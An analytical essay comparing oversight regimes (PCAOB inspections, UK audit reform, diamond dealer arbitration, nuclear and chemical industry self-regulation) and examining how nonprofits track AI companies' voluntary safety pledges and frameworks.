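Inspectors were more willing than peer reviewers to find fault. Lennox and Pittman examined the 545 inspection reports that the PCAOB issued up to the end of 2007, and 54% of them listed at least one problem. The average inspection report listed 1.34 problems, compared with 0.98 for the average peer review. These averages aren't strictly comparable, because inspectors list every serious problem in the audits they sample, while peer reviewers listed only those that affected the firm as a whole. Another study covered 316 early reports on small firms and found that 22 of the inspections had led a client to correct its published accounts.

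The PCAOB's inspectors also used the old system's results. They apparently thought that peer reviews could identify weak firms, and inspected those firms first. Among firms that had a peer review on record, 12% of those inspected in 2004 had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3% of those inspected in 2005 and none of those inspected in 2006 and 2007.

Clients reacted less to inspection reports than they had to peer reviews. Of the firms whose reports listed several problems, 32% gained clients overall in the following year and 34% lost them. Many of these were large firms, which gain and lose clients all the time, so Lennox and Pittman used regressions to control for size, earlier changes in clients and pending lawsuits. They found no statistically significant link between the problems in a report and a firm's later success in winning and keeping clients.

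This doesn't prove that clients ignored the reports. Firms with no reported problems did somewhat better than firms with several, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual level before the controls, which weakened it further. Peer review opinions had a clearer effect in the same kind of test, although far fewer firms had received bad ones.

Lennox and Pittman blame the difference on what the PCAOB leaves out of its public reports. Clients had paid attention to a peer reviewer's overall opinion and to weaknesses in a firm's quality controls. They paid less attention to problems in individual audits, which are the only problems the PCAOB publishes.

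Peer review also lost much of its value for judging the auditors of public companies. From 2004, reviewers looked only at audits of other organizations, mainly private companies, to avoid duplicating the inspections. Many firms then left the program, and those with bad reviews were the most likely to leave. Masten and Prüfer's model predicts that good courts will weaken a community's own sanctions, and something similar happened here. The new inspectors had real power over audit firms, but clients had less information with which to punish a bad firm themselves.

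Some of the weakest auditors left the market. Lennox and Pittman counted 103 firms that publicly withdrew from auditing listed companies between the Act and the end of 2007. DeFond and Lennox used a broader definition in a 2011 study and found that more than 600 firms with fewer than 100 public clients had left. The firms that left had worse peer reviews and inspection reports than those that stayed. Their former clients were more likely to get a going-concern warning from the next auditor, which suggests that the old one had been too lenient. The study can't fully separate the effect of inspection from other effects of the Act, such as higher costs, which might also have driven out small firms.

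Foreign auditors provide a cleaner test. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every firm that audits a company listed in the United States, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors it could inspect more often issued going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients manipulated their profits less. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began. Inspection also seemed to help in countries that already had their own audit regulator.

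Governments did not refuse inspections at random, so other changes in those countries could explain part of the difference. Still, auditors in countries that allowed inspections improved because inspectors could come, whether or not they had come yet. This kind of pressure can work even if outside readers don't understand the reports.

Publication seems to matter too, at least for companies that want to borrow. In *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, Shroff studied companies outside the United States whose auditors the PCAOB had inspected. The companies' accounts became more reliable after the inspections, but their borrowing and investment didn't change until the PCAOB published the inspection reports. Their long-term debt then rose by 11.5% and their investment by 10.9%, relative to similar companies. The effects were stronger for companies that had trouble raising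 money and for those with smaller auditors. This suggests that some people do use the reports, although lenders abroad may have known less about these auditors beforehand than American clients knew about theirs.

Auditors don't always accept the inspectors' findings. In Lennox and Pittman's sample, about a fifth of the firms with reported problems publicly disagreed with them. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* cites interviews in which auditors attributed bad findings to differences in professional judgment. It adds that inspectors don't choose audits at random, so a problem in one audit may not be typical of the firm's work.

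The evidence suggests that public inspection was better at improving audits, but peer review was better at showing clients which firms were weak. A legislature could have had both benefits by requiring inspectors to publish their overall judgment of each firm.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the PCAOB as a model for overseeing private auditors of AI companies. Its proposed overseer would set standards, inspect the auditors, revoke their credentials and fine them for serious violations. The paper also suggests having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Peer reviewers and PCAOB inspectors mostly examine the first auditor's files instead. Repeating an audit would cost much more than reviewing files, but it would measure the first audit's quality more directly.

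### An attempt to abolish the Board

In April 2025 the House Financial Services Committee voted 30 to 22, along party lines, to move the PCAOB's work into the SEC. The proposal would have funded oversight with tax money instead of a fee on companies, CFO Dive reported. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, opposed it and pointed out that the idea was decades old, according to Accounting Today's *House tax bill includes provision eliminating PCAOB*. The House passed the proposal in May as part of a large tax and spending bill.

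Republicans were using a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Cooley's *The Coming SEC-PCAOB Merger?* warned that few legislators would change their vote on such a large bill because of the PCAOB, and that the only likely obstacle was a ruling by the Senate parliamentarian, who decides what counts as a budget measure. In June the parliamentarian ruled that the merger proposal didn't count, so it dropped out of the bill and the PCAOB, which Congress had created almost unanimously, survived.

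If anything, the merger would have completed the state's takeover, rather than giving power back to the profession, by replacing a corporation at arm's length from the government with a federal agency. The PCAOB's existing rules would have carried over, and Thomson Reuters' *SEC staff preparing in case PCAOB is eliminated* reported that the SEC was getting ready to take on standard-setting and inspections. The merger could still have weakened oversight, because Congress can cut an agency's tax funding more easily than it can stop a separate fee.

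The SEC can change the PCAOB substantially without a new law. A 2010 Supreme Court decision allowed it to remove the Board's members at will. In July 2025 Williams resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. By the following summer the Board had a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and several new members. The latest, Kyle Hauptman, took office in August 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in new board member*).

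The new leaders have started to loosen the rules. In June, Logothetis announced plans to revamp inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The same month, the Board proposed to repeal parts of a 2024 standard on quality control, including one that would have made the largest firms bring in an outside expert to evaluate their systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August, the Board said it would close its investor advocate's office within weeks (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

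In November the Board approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, down from about $400 million for 2025. The SEC still has to approve it. The Board also plans to concentrate its investigations on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). This would save money, but a careless audit does no visible harm until the company gets into trouble, and Andersen's audits of Enron would have looked harmless on this test for several years.

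It is too early to tell whether inspections have become softer. On August 13, 2026, the PCAOB published reports on the six largest firms, which showed large improvements at the four biggest. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that the improvement was too large to be plausible. If the trend since 2022 had continued, 17% of the inspected audits would have had serious problems, or 14% with the 2022 figures left out. The PCAOB had announced the previous year's gains with a press release and a staff study, but it said nothing about these.

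Better audits and weaker inspections would both produce fewer reported problems, so the totals alone can't show whether audits have improved. Clients and investors also have fewer ways to check than they did before 2002, because peer reviewers no longer examine audits of public companies. If the PCAOB became weaker, peer review of those audits wouldn't resume unless the profession rebuilt it.

### Britain after Carillion

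Britain had its own scandal in January 2018, when Carillion, a large construction company and government contractor, collapsed. The audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), lacked a proper legal basis and relied partly on voluntary payments from the industry. Later that year an official review by John Kingman, formerly of the Treasury, made 83 recommendations, chiefly to replace the FRC with a new regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, whose powers would be set by law.

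The government accepted this in March 2019 but didn't pass a law. Ministers shelved the plan in November 2023, as City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to ‘avoid’ costs on firms* recounts. A new government promised a draft bill in July 2024, which the FRC (2024) welcomed, but dropped it in January 2026.

In *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation*, McDougall (2026) gave three reasons for not legislating now: some of the reforms would raise costs for business when the government wanted growth, audits had improved since Carillion, and Parliament was short of time. The minister still promised to give the FRC a proper legal basis at some point.

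The second reason means that reform without a law had weakened the case for one. The FRC had carried out more than half of Kingman's recommendations without legislation, hiring more staff and new leaders. An earlier minister, Kevin Hollinrake, had told a committee of the UK Parliament that audits would probably improve significantly without legislation, and that legislation should be a last resort. These reforms had the same effect as forestalling, whether or not anyone intended it.

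Gill, in *The government is wrong to ditch plans for the Audit and Reporting*, accepts that the FRC has improved but points to gaps that only a law can close. Voluntary contributions still provide nearly 40% of the FRC's income. It can punish company directors only if they are accountants, and it can't force most unlisted companies to give it information. Kingman complained that the FRC had to work "through persuasion rather than through power". Gill worries that the improvements will fade as politicians lose interest, since nothing in law protects them.

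ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, said in *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026) that it was disappointed by the decision. Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026) reported that shareholder and business groups had told the government that more companies might collapse without adequate warning. Even the FRC's chair, Jan du Plessis, thought the government should have abolished the FRC as planned, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Should Have Replaced Audit Watchdog, Its Chairman Says* (2026). This support wasn't enough to make the bill a priority eight years after the scandal.

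A scandal doesn't always produce a statute, even when the government, the regulator and much of the industry agree on one. In the United States, WorldCom's announcement came while a detailed bill was on its way to the Senate floor. Britain had no bill ready in 2018, and by the time it agreed on what to do, the anger over Carillion had faded. The American scandals of the 1970s also led to self-regulation instead of a new regulator. Timing probably explains part of the difference, but three cases are too few to tell how much, and Carillion was also a smaller shock to investors than Enron and WorldCom together.

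In September 2026 the British government proposed exempting more companies from mandatory audits, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Firms freed from ‘pen-pushing paperwork’ and costly red tape* (2026). Those companies could then decide whether an audit was worth paying for, which would reverse a legal duty more completely than anything the PCAOB's critics have proposed.

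## Private orders that lasted: diamonds, nuclear power and chemicals

New York's diamond dealers have settled one another's disputes since the 1930s. American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since shortly after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and American chemical companies have followed a shared safety program since 1988.

All three systems still exist, but their results differ. The diamond dealers' system worked well for a long time and then weakened. The nuclear scheme, backed by a federal regulator, probably made plants safer. The chemical program continued after two studies found that its members did worse on pollution than comparable companies.

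### The diamond dealers' club

When the law professor Lisa Bernstein described the diamond trade in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), the De Beers cartel controlled more than 80% of the world's uncut diamonds and required payment within seven days, but a manufacturer took three or four months to sort, cut and sell the stones. Dealers therefore lent to each other constantly, often on a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche* ("luck and blessing"), which made a deal binding without paperwork.

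Many of them belonged to the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had about 2,000 members. Applicants needed two years in the business, and the club posted their pictures for ten days so that members could object. Applicants also had to agree to take any diamond dispute with another member to the club's arbitrators. A member who went to court instead faced a fine or expulsion, and the court wouldn't hear the case because the agreement was binding.

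Members filed about 150 complaints a year, and only 30 to 40 went to judgment. Members elected dealers as arbitrators. The arbitrators relied on trade custom, common sense and some Jewish law, and they never explained their decisions. In one case a dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it. The arbitrators made the accuser apologize publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

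The club kept a ruling secret as long as the loser paid. After ten working days without payment, it posted the ruling and the loser's picture on the wall and notified the other diamond exchanges around the world, about twenty in all, which had agreed to enforce each other's judgments. It could also suspend or expel the member. It preferred suspension, because an expelled dealer had nothing left to lose and might sue. A rabbinical court could also ban Orthodox Jewish dealers from the community.

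A dealer who had lost a case could still save his reputation by paying, so the threat of publicity gave him a strong reason to pay quickly. Publishing a bad grade on a public scorecard removes that threat.

Public courts could still enforce the club's awards, as they can in commercial arbitration generally. The winner could ask a New York court to confirm an award, and the loser then owed the club's 15% surcharge for legal costs. Winners rarely needed to, because a public case would have damaged the loser's reputation. Courts could also intervene when the club's procedure was unfair. In 1984, one sent a case to an independent arbitrator after a letter circulated in the club accusing the plaintiff of sympathy for the Palestine Liberation Organization.

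The club's power had limits even inside the trade. In the early 1980s it expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the industry in the press. Bernstein thinks it really expelled him for publishing a price list, which made it easier for outsiders to compete. But Rapaport hadn't cheated anybody, so dealers had no reason to avoid him. He sued, settled and rejoined, and later became one of the club's arbitrators.

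### Why dealers didn't run off with the stones

Bernstein argues that dealers chose private law because it served them better than the courts did. A lawsuit in New York could take three years, and judges seldom compensated a dealer for deals missed while the money was tied up. Richman, in *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation*, argues instead that courts can't enforce a credit sale of diamonds, because a thief can carry a fortune in them across a border and sell it almost anywhere. Many other trades could copy the dealers if Bernstein is right, but if Richman is, diamonds are an extreme case and a poor model for trades where courts can find the defendant.

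The club's own penalties have the same weakness, since expulsion doesn't deter someone who has already left. The simple game of repeated trade shows how large the temptation can be. A broker who earns a 1% commission on a $500,000 parcel makes $5,000. Stealing the parcel and selling it at full value would bring in the same amount as 100 such deals, so a = 100. Even if every theft is discovered (p = 1), future trade has to be worth at least 99 deals to keep the broker honest. At one deal a week, that is nearly two years of work, so a broker planning to retire next year would gain by stealing.

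Family businesses lengthen this horizon. Dealers often bring in their children and hope to leave them the firm. The children start with the family's reputation, so a theft at the end of a dealer's career would ruin the next generation. Many brokers have no such business to pass on, but they often belong to ultra-Orthodox communities and would lose their place there, as well as their work, if they stole. Richman thinks these ties let members make credible promises that outsiders can't. The ties also keep outsiders out of the trade, which protects existing dealers from competition.

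The trade also limited the temptation to break deals. According to Bernstein, this was partly why dealers usually sold the largest stones at public auctions. De Beers, a large monopoly, helped keep order at the top of the market by giving its direct customers better stones if they followed its rules.

Bernstein found that dealers rarely broke contracts. The evidence comes largely from dealers and the club's own rules, and there is no comparison group. Still, dealers would hardly have kept lending to each other on a handshake if default had been common.

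The trade has since become much larger and more varied. The Palanpuri Jains, a religious community from Gujarat in India, built a cutting industry that by 2008 polished nine out of ten diamonds and employed more than 700,000 people. Their own family networks worked in much the same way. One Indian dealer said his business had stayed small because he had no brother to send to Antwerp. Richman expected trouble where two networks met, because each could discipline only its own members.

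After campaigners publicized how rebel groups in Africa used diamonds to pay for wars, governments set up the Kimberley Process in 2002, which requires a government certificate of origin for each international shipment of rough stones. The certificate gives buyers some assurance about where a diamond came from but doesn't help a dealer collect a debt.

*An Autopsy of Cooperation* (Richman, 2017) reports that trust among diamond merchants had eroded and that they had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. But the club's representative still called arbitration its most important service in an interview for Rapaport News' *New York Adapting to Changing Diamond Market*.

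Dealers have also gone to the police. OCCRP's *Israel* (2016) describes how three dealers' complaints about a broker led to an investigation of a suspected $65 million fraud at the Israeli exchange. Fortune's *New York diamond dealer indicted in scheme to swindle dealers* (2024) reports that prosecutors in New York charged a dealer with swapping other merchants' diamonds for lab-grown fakes while pretending to weigh them. A few criminal cases can't show that fraud has become more common. But private arbitrators can't arrest anyone, and dealers evidently want the police involved when the sums are large.

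### Three Mile Island and the other reactors

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident released little radiation, but it alarmed the country. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later concluded that the public reaction had kept the nuclear industry from expanding for more than thirty years. Most people couldn't tell careful operators from careless ones, so the accident hurt every company in the industry.

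Each operator therefore had a reason to care about the others' safety. Suppose an accident would cost the plant's owner $2 billion and cost each of 25 other operators $200 million through shutdowns, new rules and canceled projects. A repair that reduces the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth $20 million to the owner and another $50 million to the rest. If the repair costs $40 million, the owner will skip it unless the others apply pressure. (Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute if damages from an accident exceed the responsible company's insurance.)

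In 1979 the presidential commission on Three Mile Island said that meeting federal requirements wasn't enough and that the industry should police its own standards of excellence. Later that year the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees wrote the first detailed history of this change, *Hostages of Each Other*, and presents the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

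### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

INPO sends teams, which include staff from other utilities, to compare how people run a plant with standards stricter than the federal rules. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, found that INPO was evaluating each plant about every 17 months. By 2010, the interval was 24 months and the program covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

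INPO has no legal authority. After evaluating a plant, it gives the plant a confidential grade, and it presents the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant did badly has to face the other chief executives, who are best able to understand the grade and whose own companies the plant has put at risk. INPO has described its board as twelve chief executives and two presidents from its member utilities, so the people applying the pressure also run the organization.

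Insurance adds a financial reason to cooperate. INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities sponsor. It insures their property and covers part of the cost of replacement power when a reactor is out of service. A bad evaluation can raise a plant's premium. The GAO found that the separate companies selling liability insurance didn't get the reports.

The public doesn't get them either. INPO told the GAO that if outsiders could read its criticism, utilities would be less candid and would concentrate on defending themselves and meeting the legal minimum. This seems plausible, since INPO depends on engineers to volunteer their mistakes. But secrecy also prevents people who live near a plant from checking whether the peer pressure works.

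### The regulator behind it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at every plant, and can fine an operator or shut a reactor down. Its inspectors have to read INPO's reports and make sure the NRC knows about any serious safety problem. In 1991 they weren't allowed to keep copies or use the reports as a basis for regulatory action. The GAO found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections.

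The NRC had earlier let INPO's work replace some of its own. NRC teams examined management at ten plants in fiscal year 1981, then cut back to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar and more thorough work. The GAO also found about twelve cases over two years in which the NRC decided not to send a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. NRC notices are public and INPO's warnings aren't, so each decision avoided some duplicate work but kept information from the public. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless.

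The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO could depend on the regulator. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure may have helped remove them, but only after the NRC had stopped the plant from earning money.

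Courts have also limited how far the NRC can leave a task to INPO. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set requirements for training nuclear workers. The NRC instead issued a policy statement that relied on INPO's accreditation of training programs. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that this wasn't enough, because Congress had asked for binding rules. The NRC adopted a binding rule in 1993, and INPO continued to accredit the programs.

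### Did the plants become safer?

American reactors became more reliable. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. No American commercial reactor has had a core meltdown since Three Mile Island. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, reports that worker safety, public safety and reliability improved over the previous twenty years. It credits INPO, but also the utilities, a strong independent regulator, and the NRC's greater focus on the most serious risks.

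Nobody can separate these causes cleanly, because INPO covered every plant and the NRC changed its rules at the same time. Plant ownership also changed. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and mergers were associated with a 10% increase in reactors' operating efficiency, mostly through fewer and shorter outages. Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a company can keep a reactor running when it should stop for repairs.

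Critics give the nuclear industry less credit. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* says that whatever safety culture the industry had came from the protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants.

Inspections can miss serious problems, as they did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In the mid-1980s, a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled a vital cooling system there, less than a year after an NRC team had examined the plant's management. The NRC responded with inspections that looked at the equipment itself. In 2002, workers at the plant discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it in time, so two layers of inspection can miss the same problem.

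The oil industry is a rough comparison. Its trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, wrote safety standards and also lobbied against government rules. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had become easy for almost any operator to meet. The federal regulator copied many of these weak standards into its own rules. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both.

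European governments also regulated drilling differently, so the lack of a body like INPO can't explain the whole gap. But unlike the petroleum institute, INPO left lobbying to other organizations and could set demanding standards without giving regulators an argument for stricter laws.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas and killed thousands of people. Its majority owner was Union Carbide, an American company. The next summer a leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to the hospital. The public blamed the whole industry, so other chemical companies now had the same problem as the nuclear operators.

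Canada's chemical association launched a program called Responsible Care in 1985, and the American association adopted it in 1988. Members had to sign a set of principles and follow codes on preventing pollution, running plants safely, preparing for emergencies, transporting chemicals, protecting workers and managing products. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. The association could in theory expel a member that ignored the codes, but in the program's first decade it relied on persuasion and peer pressure.

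Congress also passed a law in 1986 that required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals each year, and the government published the figures. Researchers could therefore check a private program against public data, which outsiders can't do with INPO's grades.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the best-known study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, in 2000. They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighted each plant's releases by toxicity, and compared the result with the level expected for a plant of its size and industry. Companies that joined already tended to pollute more than similar companies, and after the program started, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit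 from the program's reputation without making the improvements.

A simple comparison like this could be unfair to the program if companies with harder problems were more likely to join. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in 2013, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted whether a company would join from the characteristics of its other plants, which should influence the company's decision but not directly affect pollution at the plant in question. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase equaled three or four years of progress.

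The method fails if something else about a company, such as old technology, affects all its plants. Companies also reported their own releases, and members might have measured theirs more carefully than non-members did. But the two studies have consistent results, and neither found any sign that the program reduced pollution.

Responsible Care did better on accidents. In a companion study of nearly 3,000 plants over the same years, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that the program cut the likelihood of an accident by 69%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. Accidents are arguably the fairer test of the program's original aim, because Bhopal was an accident. The difference makes sense if members watched one another mainly for risks they shared, since a publicized explosion hurts every chemical company, but few people notice when one plant's routine emissions fall more slowly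 than another's.

The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, defends the program by citing large reductions in members' emissions since 1988 and members' injury rates well below the manufacturing average. The reductions are real, but nonmembers' emissions were falling too. Even without the program, a decline of 4% a year would cut pollution by about 41% in thirteen years. The injury comparison has a similar problem, because chemical plants differ from other factories in many ways besides Responsible Care.

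The council accepted part of the criticism. In the 2000s it replaced self-assessment with a management system that independent auditors had to certify, and it began to publish more data on members' performance. Auditors could find, for example, that a company had no working procedure for investigating a spill. But they don't certify that emissions are below any particular level, and the company pays them. The data in all three studies end before certification took effect, so they can't show whether it helped.

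### Why weak programs survive

Responsible Care could survive its poor results on pollution because members got other benefits from it. A company that left the program would also have had to leave the trade association and lose its lobbying and contacts. The program also gave the industry something to show legislators, which may have helped forestall stricter laws. None of these benefits depended much on whether members polluted less than their competitors. Diamond dealers, by contrast, pay for club membership partly to avoid losing money to cheats, and they lose that protection if arbitration stops working. The diamond club's survival is therefore better evidence that its system worked, though members also valued its trading floor and contacts.

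Another accident would badly hurt INPO's members, so they have good reasons to want its inspections to work. But no one has tested whether INPO could do the job alone, because the NRC was there before it and kept its powers throughout. A co-chair of the oil spill commission suggested a similar body for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The following year, the oil industry created a Center for Offshore Safety but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, the lobbying group whose standards the commission had criticized.

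## AI safety pledges and the groups that track them

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House about testing, securing and reporting on their models. Nine more companies signed up over the next year. Developers have since made a second set of promises in Seoul and written long safety policies of their own, and several nonprofits now track whether they keep them. These groups can easily spot when a developer breaks or weakens a pledge, but it is much less clear whether the developer then faces consequences.

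### What the companies promised

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to attack their own models to find dangerous behavior, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals these can run a copy. Finally, they promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what new models can and can't do, study harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

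The White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described a "duty to make sure their products are safe" before release but set no standard for "safe". The July promises covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could release a model exactly as capable as its best rival's without being bound by them. The September version instead compared each new model with the signatory's own best model. Some of the promises called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted that they didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

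The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues took effect.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more precise. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. If a company couldn't keep the risks below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". By February 2025, the number of signatories had risen to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

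But each company chose its own thresholds, tested its own models, and could keep some commercially sensitive details secret. The pledge also had no legal force. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as an unenacted private-sector proposal.

At an earlier summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

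A safety framework is mostly a set of if-then rules. For example, a developer might test whether a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If it could, the developer would have to install filters that block such requests and improve its security against theft. If those protections weren't ready, the developer would have to wait until they were.

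Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) both signed in Seoul, but the Future of Life Institute found in mid-2026 that neither had published a framework, more than a year after the deadline. These are clear breaches, since anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. The institute still gave companies without frameworks a little credit for signing safety commitments.

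### Who keeps the records

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its AI Safety Index is the broadest of the scorecards. For the July 2026 edition, staff gathered evidence on each company from its publications, news reports and test results, and emailed each company a 35-question survey. Reviewers then graded the companies in up to six areas, depending on their expertise, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the area scores to get an overall score, where 4.0 is an A.

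| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

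"Existential safety" here means a company's preparation for extreme risks from AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

The index covers much more than pledges. Its grade for current harms, for instance, reflects lawsuits over suicides and the companies' work for the military. A company can therefore get a low grade even if it promises little and keeps its word, or rank first after abandoning an ambitious promise.

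SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates only the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

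The low scores come partly from vague wording. In many frameworks, the company "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Outsiders can't easily tell when a company has broken such a promise. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits. Some had also weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

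These scores measure what a company has promised in writing, whether or not it keeps those promises. That gives companies a reason to promise more, which is useful if they have to keep their promises later but encourages overpromising if they can easily drop them.

METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares the frameworks and describes what they have in common, but doesn't score them. It also helped create them by introducing the idea in 2023.

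The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, comes closest to tracking the pledges themselves. When the Seoul deadline arrived in February 2025, the group published a report card on what each signatory had produced. In its announcement, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, it faulted the companies overall but credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The group presents the grades as its own opinion of the policies and, where there was evidence, of how well companies followed them.

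### What the trackers can see

All four trackers are nonprofits and don't depend on fees from the companies they judge. The Future of Life Institute's largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. METR relies mainly on donations and says it doesn't charge developers for its evaluations. The trackers have therefore avoided the main weakness of bond rating agencies and auditors, which is that an unhappy client can leave.

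Donor funding gives readers less control over a scorecard's quality. Moody's early readers could stop buying its book if the ratings were useless, but nobody has to pay for an AI scorecard. Developers can also easily dismiss a campaign group's bad grades as part of its campaign. The institute organized an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement. The head of a group that lobbies for AI regulation sits on the review panel. None of this makes the grades wrong, and the institute publishes its evidence for others to check.

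The larger limit is access. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what companies choose to publish, and it has to assume that their official reports are true. By contrast, a peer reviewer could read an audit firm's working papers, and INPO's teams can walk through a nuclear plant. The Institute can't judge how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Five of the nine companies answered its 2026 survey. xAI didn't, for the first time since the index began, and neither did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

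Outside testers get more direct access to the models, but often on terms the developer sets. The institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testing finished.

### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most systematic attempt to compare companies' promises with their conduct. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments' own wording, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats and whether it reported its models' limitations. It answers every question for all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

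Two researchers independently scored each company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%, and settled the rest with their coauthors. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as "protecting children". Meta got the point for that one because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

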